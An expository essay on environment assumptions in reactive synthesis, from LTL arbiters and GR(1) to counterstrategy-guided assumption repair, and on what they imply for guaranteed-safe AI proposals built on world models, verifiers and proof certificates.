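# Environment Assumptions in Reactive Synthesis and What They Teach About AI Safety Guarantees

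## What is a guarantee under assumptions?

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a system from a logical specification of its required behavior. A reactive system runs indefinitely and keeps exchanging signals with its surroundings, as hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers do. Unlike a sorting program, which reads a list, returns an answer and stops, a traffic light controller keeps running, and whether it works correctly depends on the whole history of cars arriving and lights changing. A system's environment is everything it interacts with but does not control.

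A synthesized system comes with a mathematical guarantee that it meets its specification whatever the environment does. Many useful specifications can't be guaranteed this way, because the environment could make any system violate them. Engineers therefore write down assumptions about the environment, and the system is guaranteed to meet its specification only if those assumptions hold. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI also offer a conditional guarantee, a proof that an AI system is safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Such a model consists of many assumptions.

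Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1957, and Büchi and Landweber solved it in principle in 1969, as Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*. Their method was far too slow to use. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied the problem for temporal logic, with the environment as an adversary, and showed that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification. That result discouraged most practitioners. Interest revived in 2006, when Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar published an efficient method for a restricted kind of specification called GR(1).

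### An arbiter in temporal logic

The standard example in reactive synthesis is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, between two clients. Client 1 requests the resource by switching on a signal r1, and the arbiter grants it by switching on g1. Client 2 has the corresponding signals r2 and g2. The requests are inputs, which the environment controls, and the grants are outputs, which the system controls. Time runs in discrete steps, and at each step every signal is on or off. A run of the arbiter is an infinite sequence of these on/off settings.

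Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about such sequences. It takes the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds operators that refer to time:

| Operator | Name | True at a given step if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at the following step | r1 → X g1: a request now brings a grant one step later |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step | r1 → F g1: a request now brings a grant sooner or later |
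| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬(g1 ∧ g2): the two grants are never on together |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ holds at every step before the first ψ, or for ever if ψ never comes | ¬g1 W r1: client 1 gets no grant before it first asks |

The operators can be nested. For example, GF φ means that at every step, φ holds then or at some later step, so φ holds infinitely often. The ordinary "until" operator, written U, differs from W because it requires ψ to hold eventually.

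The basic arbiter needs three formulas:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
- G(r1 → F g1)
- G(r2 → F g2)

*A High-Level LTL Synthesis Format* (2016), which defines a common file format for synthesis problems, uses the same arbiter as its worked example. Finkbeiner draws a five-state machine that answers each request with a grant, then points out that a much simpler machine would also work, one that ignores the requests and alternates grants between client 1 and client 2. Every request is eventually granted and the two grants never coincide, so this machine satisfies all three formulas.

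Real tools do find this sort of solution. In *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023), a variant of the arbiter must also pause after each grant, and the synthesis tool Strix produced a machine for it that issues grants regardless of the requests. This machine satisfies the specification because none of the formulas makes a grant depend on a request, so a designer who wants that dependence has to specify it.

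### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis algorithms treat the problem as an infinite game between the environment and the system. At each step the environment picks the inputs, then the system picks the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. A strategy for the system is a rule that determines its next output from everything that has happened so far. The strategy is winning if the system always wins by following it, whatever inputs the environment picks. For LTL specifications, finite memory is always enough, so a winning strategy can serve directly as the design of a circuit.

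Treating the environment as an opponent is a way to cover every possible sequence of inputs, including the unlucky ones. It does not attribute motives to the environment. The clients on a bus, for example, are not trying to starve each other.

A specification is realizable if some system satisfies it however the environment behaves. If no such system exists, the specification is unrealizable and the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, which can help an engineer find what the specification is missing.

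Realizability is a stronger requirement than consistency. For example, G(g ↔ X r) requires the output g to be on now exactly when the input r will be on at the next step. Many sequences satisfy this formula, but no system can enforce it, because the system would have to know an input that has not arrived yet. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, remarked that a specification of this kind "requires clairvoyance". Researchers in the early 1980s overlooked this difference and extracted programs from any consistent specification. Those programs were acceptable only if the environment fully cooperated.

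Pnueli's slides also contain a more practical example of failure. In this version of the arbiter, a client keeps its request on until the grant arrives and switches it off when it has finished with the resource. The arbiter may withdraw the grant only once the request is off. The guarantees are mutual exclusion and, for each client, GF(g = r), which means that the grant signal matches the request signal infinitely often, so no request goes unanswered forever.

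This specification is unrealizable because the environment has a counterstrategy in which both clients make requests. If the arbiter grants neither, both wait forever. If it grants client 1, client 1 never lets go, so mutual exclusion keeps g2 off and client 2 waits forever. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) also discusses a two-client arbiter in which the system has no winning strategy while the clients' moves are unconstrained.

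The specification was missing an assumption most people would have taken for granted, that clients give the resource back. Formally, this is GF ¬(r ∧ g) for each client, which means that infinitely often the client is not both requesting and holding the resource. Adding this assumption makes the specification realizable.

### The four cases of Ass → Gua

The repaired arbiter has the standard form of a specification in this field. Write Ass for all the assumptions joined together and Gua for all the guarantees. The synthesis problem is then to find a system that satisfies

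Ass → Gua

against every environment. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its left side is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, set out the consequences as a payoff matrix with three ones and a single zero. For the arbiter whose clients must release the resource, the four cases look like this:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Score | Example |
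|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | Both clients release the resource after use, and both get their turn |
| true | false | 0 | Client 1 always releases the resource, but client 2 waits for ever |
| false | true | 1 | Client 1 never releases the resource, and client 2 never asks for it |
| false | false | 1 | Client 1 never releases the resource, and client 2 waits for ever |

The system violates its specification only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not. Once an assumption has failed, the specification places no further requirements on the system, so a synthesis algorithm can choose any behaviour after that point.

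How free becomes clear from a smaller example. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, specify an arbiter that must answer each request at the very next step, on the assumption that the two clients never ask at the same moment:

G ¬(r1 ∧ r2) → ( G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) ∧ G(r1 → X g1) ∧ G(r2 → X g2) )

Without the assumption, a double request would force a double grant one step later, which the first guarantee forbids. With it, synthesis succeeds. One machine that satisfies the formula keeps both grants off for ever after the first double request. A simpler machine copies each request to the matching grant one step later, so it responds to a double request with a double grant, the collision an arbiter exists to prevent. A third machine drops one of the two requests and carries on as normal. An engineer would want the third, but all three are equally correct by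 the standard of Ass → Gua.

Bloem and colleagues (2014) accept the implication as a natural definition of correctness, but call it "a very incomplete notion of what is desirable in a system". One of their objections is that a system can reach the harmless-looking bottom half of the table by forcing the environment to break an assumption.

### Safety and liveness

Assumptions and guarantees both come in two basic kinds. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run that satisfies it. A liveness property is one where every finite beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies it.

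Mutual exclusion is a safety property because a single step with both grants on violates it, whatever happens later. The strict response rule G(r1 → X g1) is also a safety property. The relaxed version G(r1 → F g1) is a liveness property because the grant may still come, however long the wait has been. Some properties combine the two. For example, φ U ψ is equivalent to the conjunction of φ W ψ, which is a safety property, and F ψ, which is a liveness property.

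The distinction matters because it determines whether a failed assumption can be detected. "The clients never ask at the same moment" is a safety assumption, and a simple circuit could raise an alarm as soon as it is violated. "Every client eventually releases the resource" is a liveness assumption. Observation alone can never show that a client has violated it because, as the 2014 paper puts it, "we may just not have waited long enough".

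### Building a system and checking one

Verification starts from a system that somebody has already designed. A model checker, the standard automatic tool for this, takes the design and the specification and either proves that every run of the design satisfies the specification or returns a run that does not. Synthesis takes only the specification, decides whether any system satisfies it for all inputs, and produces such a system if one exists. Pnueli opened his 2006 talk by asking why anyone should verify "if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction".

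Computational complexity is a large part of the answer. LTL model checking needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable within that bound.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) combines a model checker with a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The reasoning model guesses a circuit and the checker tests it. If the circuit is wrong, the model gets the failing run and tries again. If the model judges a specification unrealizable, it must supply a winning strategy for the environment, which the checker also tests. On the 1,586 problems of the 2025 synthesis competition, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections. The best dedicated tool, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297. With its reasoning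 switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 123.

So the best results on these benchmarks now come from a method that is not correct by construction. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) notes that the output of a tool like ltlsynt needs no checking in principle, whereas a language model's output is guaranteed only by the check. For a given formula, though, the guarantee is the same however the circuit was produced. If the formula is Ass → Gua, a model checker's proof depends on Ass exactly as much as a proof by construction does. Neither method checks whether the real environment satisfies Ass or whether Gua captures what the designer wanted.

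### GR(1) and the bus arbiter

The double exponential comes from two steps in the classical algorithm. The first step translates the LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts the run if it satisfies the formula. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It may also have several possible next states for the same input, which makes it unusable as a game board. The second step removes that ambiguity and adds a second exponential. The value of 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about four billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6.

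GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", avoids both steps by limiting what a specification may contain. Assumptions and guarantees can each include conditions on the first step, on how one step may follow another, and on what must hold infinitely often. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a lift. The environment controls the call buttons, and the assumptions are that all buttons are off at the start, that a pressed button stays on until the lift arrives, and that it then goes off. The lift must start on the first floor, move at most one floor per step, and go up only if some button is on. For each floor, it must also be true infinitely often that its button is off or the lift is there.

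The "infinitely often" conditions form the core of the specification:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Each p and q is a condition on the signals, without temporal operators. Many richer properties can be rewritten in this form. For example, G(r → F g) becomes "infinitely often, no request is pending", with an extra variable that records whether a request is pending.

To solve the game, the algorithm computes the states from which the system can either force visits to a q₁ state, then a q₂ state, and so on through the list, repeating forever, or keep the play in a region where some p stays false. The second option wins because Ass → Gua is true whenever an assumption fails, even if the system caused the failure. GR(1) tools limit this slightly by reading the implication more strictly than plain logic does. They require the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long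 as the environment keeps its safety assumptions.

The number of computation steps, each of which handles whole sets of states at once, grows with m · n · N², where N is the number of states in the game. This polynomial growth in N is a great improvement, but N doubles with every additional on/off signal.

The main evidence that this works on real designs is the same paper's case study of an arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus standard. Earlier work on synthesis had dealt with toy examples. The bus connects up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, to up to 16 "slaves", such as memories, and the arbiter decides which master has the bus. The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One of the guarantees, that the arbiter treats the masters fairly, is not in ARM's standard. The researchers added it because otherwise the arbiter would not have had to serve any master.

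Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The resulting circuit worked without problems with masters and clients that the researchers had written by hand. For one master it was about the size of a manual design, but for ten it was roughly a hundred times bigger, while the manual design hardly grew. The study shows that synthesis can handle an industrial specification of modest size, but not that a chip designer would have wanted the result. *Natural Synthesis* still describes industrial adoption as limited.

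Writing the specification was also hard. ARM's document left many points open, and ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version of the formulas. The assumptions were better justified. Two of the four are liveness assumptions. One is that a master that has locked the bus for a transfer of unspecified length eventually drops its request, and the other is that the signal a slave uses to report that it is ready comes on infinitely often. If either failed, the bus could hang. But ARM's standard forbids both failures, so anyone who builds a device for this bus must make both assumptions true.

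## What do proposals for guaranteed AI safety assume about the world?

No standard like ARM's governs the surroundings of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) nevertheless proposes that developers of safety-critical AI should offer the same kind of conditional guarantee. Seventeen people wrote the paper, including AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and formal verification specialists such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett.

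The case for guaranteed safety starts from the limits of testing. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but they can't show that none remains, and their results also depend on assumptions. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a human having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars, the estimate may no longer hold. The proposal is to put such assumptions into an explicit mathematical model and prove safety relative to it.

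### Three components and three criteria

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if these components give it a quantitative guarantee that meets three criteria:

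1. The specification encodes how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.
3. The world model covers all future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them.

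A world model over-approximates the world if it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly some things that can't. A system that is safe under every behaviour the model allows is then also safe under the real ones. If the model leaves out a real behaviour, the proof doesn't cover it, and the system may be unsafe when it occurs. The verifier can't detect this omission because it takes the world model as an input, so somebody has to establish the third criterion by other means.

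Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. A standardised set of tests is level 2, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. At level 9 the verifier may prove that the probability of failure is zero, but only relative to the world model.

### Why a specification about harm needs a world model

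Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. That is enough to verify the arbiter's mutual exclusion rule, because the circuit itself produces both grant signals. It would also be enough to show that a chatbot never prints a phrase from a fixed list.

The requirement "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is different, because whether advice does harm depends on who reads it, what they do next and what follows from that. The verifier needs a description of all this to check the requirement. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is also an unsolved problem.

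The paper's examples differ greatly in how much the world model must contain. For an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model (what an attacker can and cannot do). For a self-driving car, it includes the car's other components, the weather, other road users, and people's preferences. For an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, it has to describe how the climate would respond to each intervention. The assumptions for the translation AI are about as modest as those in a typical synthesis problem, while those for the climate AI would depend on a good deal of climate science being right.

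### Six levels of world model

The paper also ranks approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column below shows what someone must still trust at each level.

| Level | World model | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | Assumptions that nobody has written down |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | The simulator's predictions, including in situations nobody tested |
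| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which developers test against models made by humans | What the generator learned beyond those human models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The physics, within the domain where it applies |
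| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

Level 5 corresponds to a synthesis problem without assumptions. It is the best level, but many useful specifications cannot be met there, just as the arbiter was unrealizable until its designers assumed that clients release the bus. Giving safe advice raises the same problem, because following almost any piece of advice would be fatal in some possible world.

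Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues think that writing them by hand gives the best understanding of what a model assumes. They concede that this may not work for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. In those cases, the model would have to come from machine learning. A language model could write it as a probabilistic program, or a learning algorithm could infer it from data.

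Learned models are prone to confident errors in novel situations. In theory, Bayesian inference solves this by keeping a distribution over models that fit the data, but the exact calculation is usually intractable, so the paper relies on approximations. Guarantees for the most general AI systems would therefore rest on the least certain premises. One system can mix levels, for instance by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker one of its social surroundings.

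### People as a set of behaviours

Human behaviour is probably the hardest thing to model. According to the paper, a model of people that was both interpretable and highly accurate would itself be an artificial general intelligence. The proposed workaround is a nondeterministic world model, which describes a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

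Synthesis treats the clients on a bus this way, and the designer faces the same choice about how much behaviour to allow. A model of a pedestrian might permit any movement at up to three metres per second, which is easy to understand and requires no psychology. But if the pedestrian may step out at any moment, a car driving past at normal speed can't be guaranteed to avoid a collision. The designer can assume that pedestrians never step into the road suddenly, and the proof may then succeed, but it no longer covers a pedestrian who does.

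A world model can also consist of very few assumptions. In reply to a sceptical reader, one of the framework's authors accepted that even the standard assumption of learning theory, that training and test data come from the same distribution, is in a sense a world model. The author added that more useful specifications would need much more, including some of the physics of the AI's surroundings and perhaps human behaviour, though it would be better to avoid modelling human behaviour. The author also said that a world model can be useful without being entirely accurate, citing the guarantees of cryptography and of verified aircraft controllers. The paper gives a simple bound for a model that has a small chance of being wrong at each step. It answers the objection that the world is too complex to model partly by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions.

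### The same guarantee in two vocabularies

Dalrymple and colleagues list program synthesis among the fields they build on, but they do not compare world models with the environment assumptions of reactive synthesis. The comparison follows from the definitions all the same:

| Reactive synthesis | Guaranteed safe AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions (Ass) | World model | The world model can include probabilities |
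| Guarantees (Gua) | Safety specification | Satisfaction can be a matter of degree, from 0 to 1 |
| Correctness proof | Verifier's certificate | The certificate may be a bound or a converging estimate |
| Synthesized system | AI system | The AI usually comes from training |

In both cases the safety claim has the form Ass → Gua. If the world departs from the model, the certificate remains valid, but no one can use it to predict what the AI will do.

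The paper's appendix makes the role of probability precise. Let S be the set of world states, A the AI's possible actions and O its possible observations. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

where Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and 𝒫 for "sets of". For each state and action, in other words, the model gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, which must fall in a permitted range.

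A synthesis game is the special case in which every distribution puts all its weight on a single outcome, so the model lists the moves open to the environment. The specification can then score 1 if every resulting run satisfies the guarantees and 0 otherwise.

Liveness assumptions don't fit this special case so easily. With finitely many states, a list of permitted next moves can't express "the client eventually releases the bus". If the client may always hold the bus for one more step, it may hold it for ever. One alternative is to assume that a client holding the bus releases it with probability at least 0.1 at every step, whatever has happened before. The chance that it still holds the bus after k steps is then at most 0.9ᵏ, which is about 0.5% for k = 50, and the chance that it never releases the bus is zero. This guarantee is more useful than "eventually" because it bounds the probability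 of a long wait. But it needs a stronger premise, because someone has to justify the 0.1, while the original assumption required only that the client release the bus at some point.

The framework also doesn't restrict how the AI is produced, and the verifier may certify the whole AI or only a particular output. This makes the proposal closer to model checking than to synthesis. In synthesis, a counterstrategy shows that no system can satisfy the specification. When a verifier fails to certify a trained AI, the AI may be unsafe, the world model may allow too many behaviors, or the verifier may not be powerful enough to find the proof.

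Finally, "safety" has a broader meaning here than in the previous section. According to a footnote in the paper, it covers the most important requirements of correct behaviour in general. A safety specification could therefore include a liveness property such as "the household robot eventually brings the patient's medicine".

### ARIA's programme moves to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple launched the £59 million programme and has since become its technical adviser. The guarantee is conditional by design. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the certificates as arguments that a controller, when combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. The theory teams are developing languages in which people, and later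 AI systems, can write such world models and soundly over-approximate real domains.

The programme has changed a great deal since 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis she published as programme director in May 2026, Ammann writes that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". She now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme focuses instead on making society more resilient.

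ARIA had already cancelled the machine learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models would probably soon have the necessary capabilities by default. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of applications to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

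ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and doesn't say that world models proved too difficult. But the programme moved to a domain where the world model can be comparatively simple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals behind the new projects, argues that attacks sent as "bits through wires" have a bounded surface that engineers can in principle describe completely. It argues that if they prove the code never leaves its specified behaviour, attackers will have no vulnerabilities left to find.

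The call is frank about what such a proof takes for granted:

- The specification is complete.
- The threat model includes the attacks that occur in practice.
- The trusted computing base, meaning the components that the proof relies on without verifying them, behaves as assumed.

Any of these may be false, so ARIA wants an independent "red team" to spend one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break each system. The argument also doesn't cover social engineering, misconfigured systems, supply-chain compromise or physical side channels, which leak information through effects such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of cyberattack costs don't depend on phishing, social engineering or supply-chain compromise, so even perfect proofs wouldn't prevent most of the costs.

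Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids, medical devices and scientific models. She suggests that in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where the causal structure is uncertain, we may have to verify a model's consistency rather than its correctness. Verifying consistency is considerably weaker than guaranteeing safety, but probably more realistic.

### Proofs are getting cheaper faster than premises

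Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's call. AI has reduced the labor required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs assume a formal account of what the machine's instructions do, and they establish only what the theorems state.

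A processor's manufacturer can be held to its documentation, but even assumptions based on it need work. ARIA notes that processor instructions are usually described only in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations disagree. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit.

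Researchers have also applied formal proof to the software around AI agents. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds whatever the AI tries to do. But the guarantee assumes that every external effect passes through the verified interface, and it does not cover faults in the underlying runtime, operating system or hardware.

### When the system learns its own world model

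If nobody can write the world model by hand, an agent might learn one suitable for formal proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this and explicitly links it to reactive synthesis. Synthesis gives guarantees but needs an explicit, finite model of the environment. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, works in much larger environments but without such guarantees. Delgrange wants agents to learn a model that a model checker can analyse, along with a continually updated measure of how far to trust it.

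The paper presents a vision and reports no experiments, but it gives a useful account of what existing methods assume. Some methods that verify an agent during training require an accurate, explicit model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. Others require the full dynamics to be known and differentiable. Estimates of a learned model's error often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state.

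Delgrange's example is a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, but forklifts it has never seen also use that route. A proof of collision avoidance based on this model would be formally correct, but the robot could still crash unless the verifier marks the shortcut as uncertified. One remedy is to keep a set of plausible models and accept a new policy only if it improves on the current one under all of them. This weakens the assumption that one particular model is right to the assumption that at least one model in the set is right.

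Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, went further and produced machine-checked proofs from learned rules. Their system plays video games that come without instructions. It explores, writes hypotheses about the rules as executable code, and revises any that an observation contradicts. It then translates the rules into Lean, a formal proof language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks every step.

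In the main experiment, a block had to reach an exit within a fixed number of actions. The researchers altered two levels and set the limits at 18 and 35 actions, each one fewer than the minimum needed to win, which they had found by searching the game program exhaustively. The system then had to prove that these levels were unwinnable. A proof that an AI can't cause some specified harm has the same structure, since it must also rule out every possible sequence of actions, including those nobody has tried.

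One way to construct such a proof uses a function V that estimates the remaining cost from each state. It must satisfy

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′)

for every legal action a that leads from state w to state w′, and V must be at most zero at the goal. Adding up these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that its total cost is at least V(w₀), where w₀ is the starting state. If V(w₀) exceeds the budget, no winning sequence fits.

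The kernel accepted a proof in all six runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had coding tools but not this method, produced none in twelve runs. Yet only four of the six proofs gave the right minimum cost. The other two gave 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36, because the learned rules left out moves that the game allowed. In the first case, the rules didn't include the block collecting fuel when it grows onto the fuel. In the second, the system had attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain was responsible.

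The kernel could not have detected these errors, because the rules were the premises of the proof. All six runs still reached the correct conclusion that the levels were unwinnable at the given budgets. But with a budget of 19 on the first level, the faulty rules would have allowed a valid proof that no win existed when one did. When the researchers told the system only that a win was possible on a smaller budget, it found both mistakes and produced correct proofs. The researchers got that hint from the game program, and nobody has an equivalent program for a hospital or a city.

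For a proof to carry over to the real game, Pan and colleagues require that the model be able to reproduce every minimum-cost winning sequence step by step, a property they call "sufficient cover". The model's minimum cost then can't exceed the real one, so a budget that is too small in the model is also too small in the game. The researchers checked the proofs against the game's actual transitions and found that five of the six could be extended to the real game. The method also assumes deterministic games with discrete actions and immediate, visible feedback.

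Making the premises explicit did help to correct them. In a further experiment, the researchers planted one false rule in a model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a situation in which the model's prediction was wrong. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had the model, the proof and access to the game. It succeeded in 29 with a list of the rules the proof depended on, and in 30 when the researchers told it which rule was false.

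## Where do environment assumptions come from?

Some assumptions come from knowledge of the surroundings. The designers of the AMBA arbiter could assume that slaves eventually report ready because ARM's standard obliges them to. Others are added because the specification is unrealizable without them, such as the assumption in Pnueli's two-client arbiter that clients give back a shared resource. Designers often discover a missing assumption this way, when synthesis fails. Alur, Moarref and Topcu point out in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* that designers usually have only a rough and incomplete model of the environment, so they easily leave assumptions out.

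### Requests, cancellations and grants

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, work through an example that they simplified from a real hardware specification, one they had found particularly hard to analyse. The environment controls the signals req and cancel, and the system controls grant. There are two guarantees:

- G(req → X F grant): after every request, a grant comes at the next step or later
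- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): after a cancellation or a grant, grant is off at the next step

The environment wins by sending a request and keeping cancel on forever from that step. The second guarantee requires grant to stay off from then on, so the request is never granted and the first guarantee fails.

The designer therefore needs an assumption about cancel, and there are many to choose from. The first four below, ordered from strongest to weakest, all make the specification realizable.

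| Assumption | In words | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | The environment never cancels | Yes |
| GF ¬cancel | cancel is off infinitely often | Yes |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | After each request, cancel is off at some later step | Yes |
| G(req → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant)) | After each request, cancel is off or grant is on at some later step | Yes |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | After each request, cancel is off at the same step or later | No |

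The strongest assumption is a poor choice because a system built on it can ignore the cancel signal. GF ¬cancel is better, but it requires the environment to keep lowering cancel even if no client ever makes a request. Under the fourth formula, the environment has to lower cancel only if a request is still waiting.

The last formula fails because of a single step of timing. In this example, the system sets grant before it receives the inputs for the same step. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 while cancel is off, which already satisfies the assumption for that request. If the system grants at step 1, the environment sends a second request at step 1, again with cancel off, and sends only cancellations from step 2. The grant at step 1 rules out another at step 2, and the cancellations rule out all later ones, so the second request gets no answer. If the system does not grant at step 1, the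 environment cancels from step 1 onward and the first request gets no answer.

It would be natural to ask for the weakest assumption that is enough, since a weaker assumption holds in more environments. Chatterjee and colleagues show that there may not be one. Take the specification

(out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂)

where the system controls out. If in₁ is sure to come eventually, the system can keep out on until it does. If in₂ is sure to come, the system can keep out off. But if the designer assumes only that one of the two will come, the system doesn't know which, and whatever it does with out at the first step may turn out to be wrong. So F in₁ and F in₂ are each enough, while the weaker assumption "F in₁ or F in₂" isn't.

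Weakening an assumption can also restrict what the system may do. Another specification in the paper requires the output to come on one step after each input, and never to be on twice in a row. It is realizable if inputs never arrive at two consecutive steps. The designer could weaken this assumption to "inputs never arrive at two consecutive steps, or at some point the system switches its output on without having received an input". If the system ever switches its output on without an input, the weaker assumption is true even when inputs arrive at consecutive steps, and the system can't meet the specification for such inputs. To succeed, the system must therefore never switch its output on without an input, although the original specification allowed it to.

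Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by restricting only the environment's moves in the synthesis game. It first finds the set of states from which both players could still meet the guarantees by cooperating, and forbids every environment move that leads out of this set. In the example with consecutive inputs, this forbids sending an input while the output is on, because the next output would then have to be both on and off. The algorithm then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to keep choosing a certain move from a certain state if the game keeps returning to that state.

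Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Finding a sufficient set from which no single move can be dropped takes polynomial time in the size of the game for simple liveness goals, such as visiting certain states infinitely often. The known time bound for general ω-regular specifications is higher.

For the request and cancel example, the algorithm produces an automaton that the researchers could not express as an LTL formula. Alur and colleagues object that users may find such automata hard to understand, and that the repaired specification may not match the designer's intent.

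### Turning counterstrategies into assumptions

Other tools start from a counterstrategy and propose short formulas that exclude it. For GR(1) specifications, the synthesis tool RATSY produces a counterstrategy as a finite machine. Each state fixes the inputs the environment sends, and the system's outputs determine the next state. This machine is often hard to follow in larger designs.

In 2011 Li and colleagues proposed a method based on templates, which are formulas with blanks for signal names. The user writes the templates, and the tool fills in the blanks in every possible way until it finds a formula that is true of the counterstrategy. The negation of that formula becomes a new assumption. Alur and colleagues dispense with the templates. Their tool treats the counterstrategy as a graph, searches it for properties that hold on every run, and negates those. It looks for three kinds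 of property:

| True on every run of the counterstrategy | Proposed assumption |
|---|---|
| FG p: from some step on, p always holds | GF ¬p: p is false infinitely often |
| F p: p holds at some step | G ¬p: p never holds |
| F(p ∧ X q): at some step p holds, and q holds at the next | G(p → X ¬q): q never holds right after p |

An environment that obeys the new assumption can't follow the old counterstrategy, but it may have another. The tool runs synthesis again. If that fails, it extracts a new counterstrategy and adds another assumption. It discards any assumption that contradicts the existing ones, because contradictory assumptions would make the specification trivially realizable.

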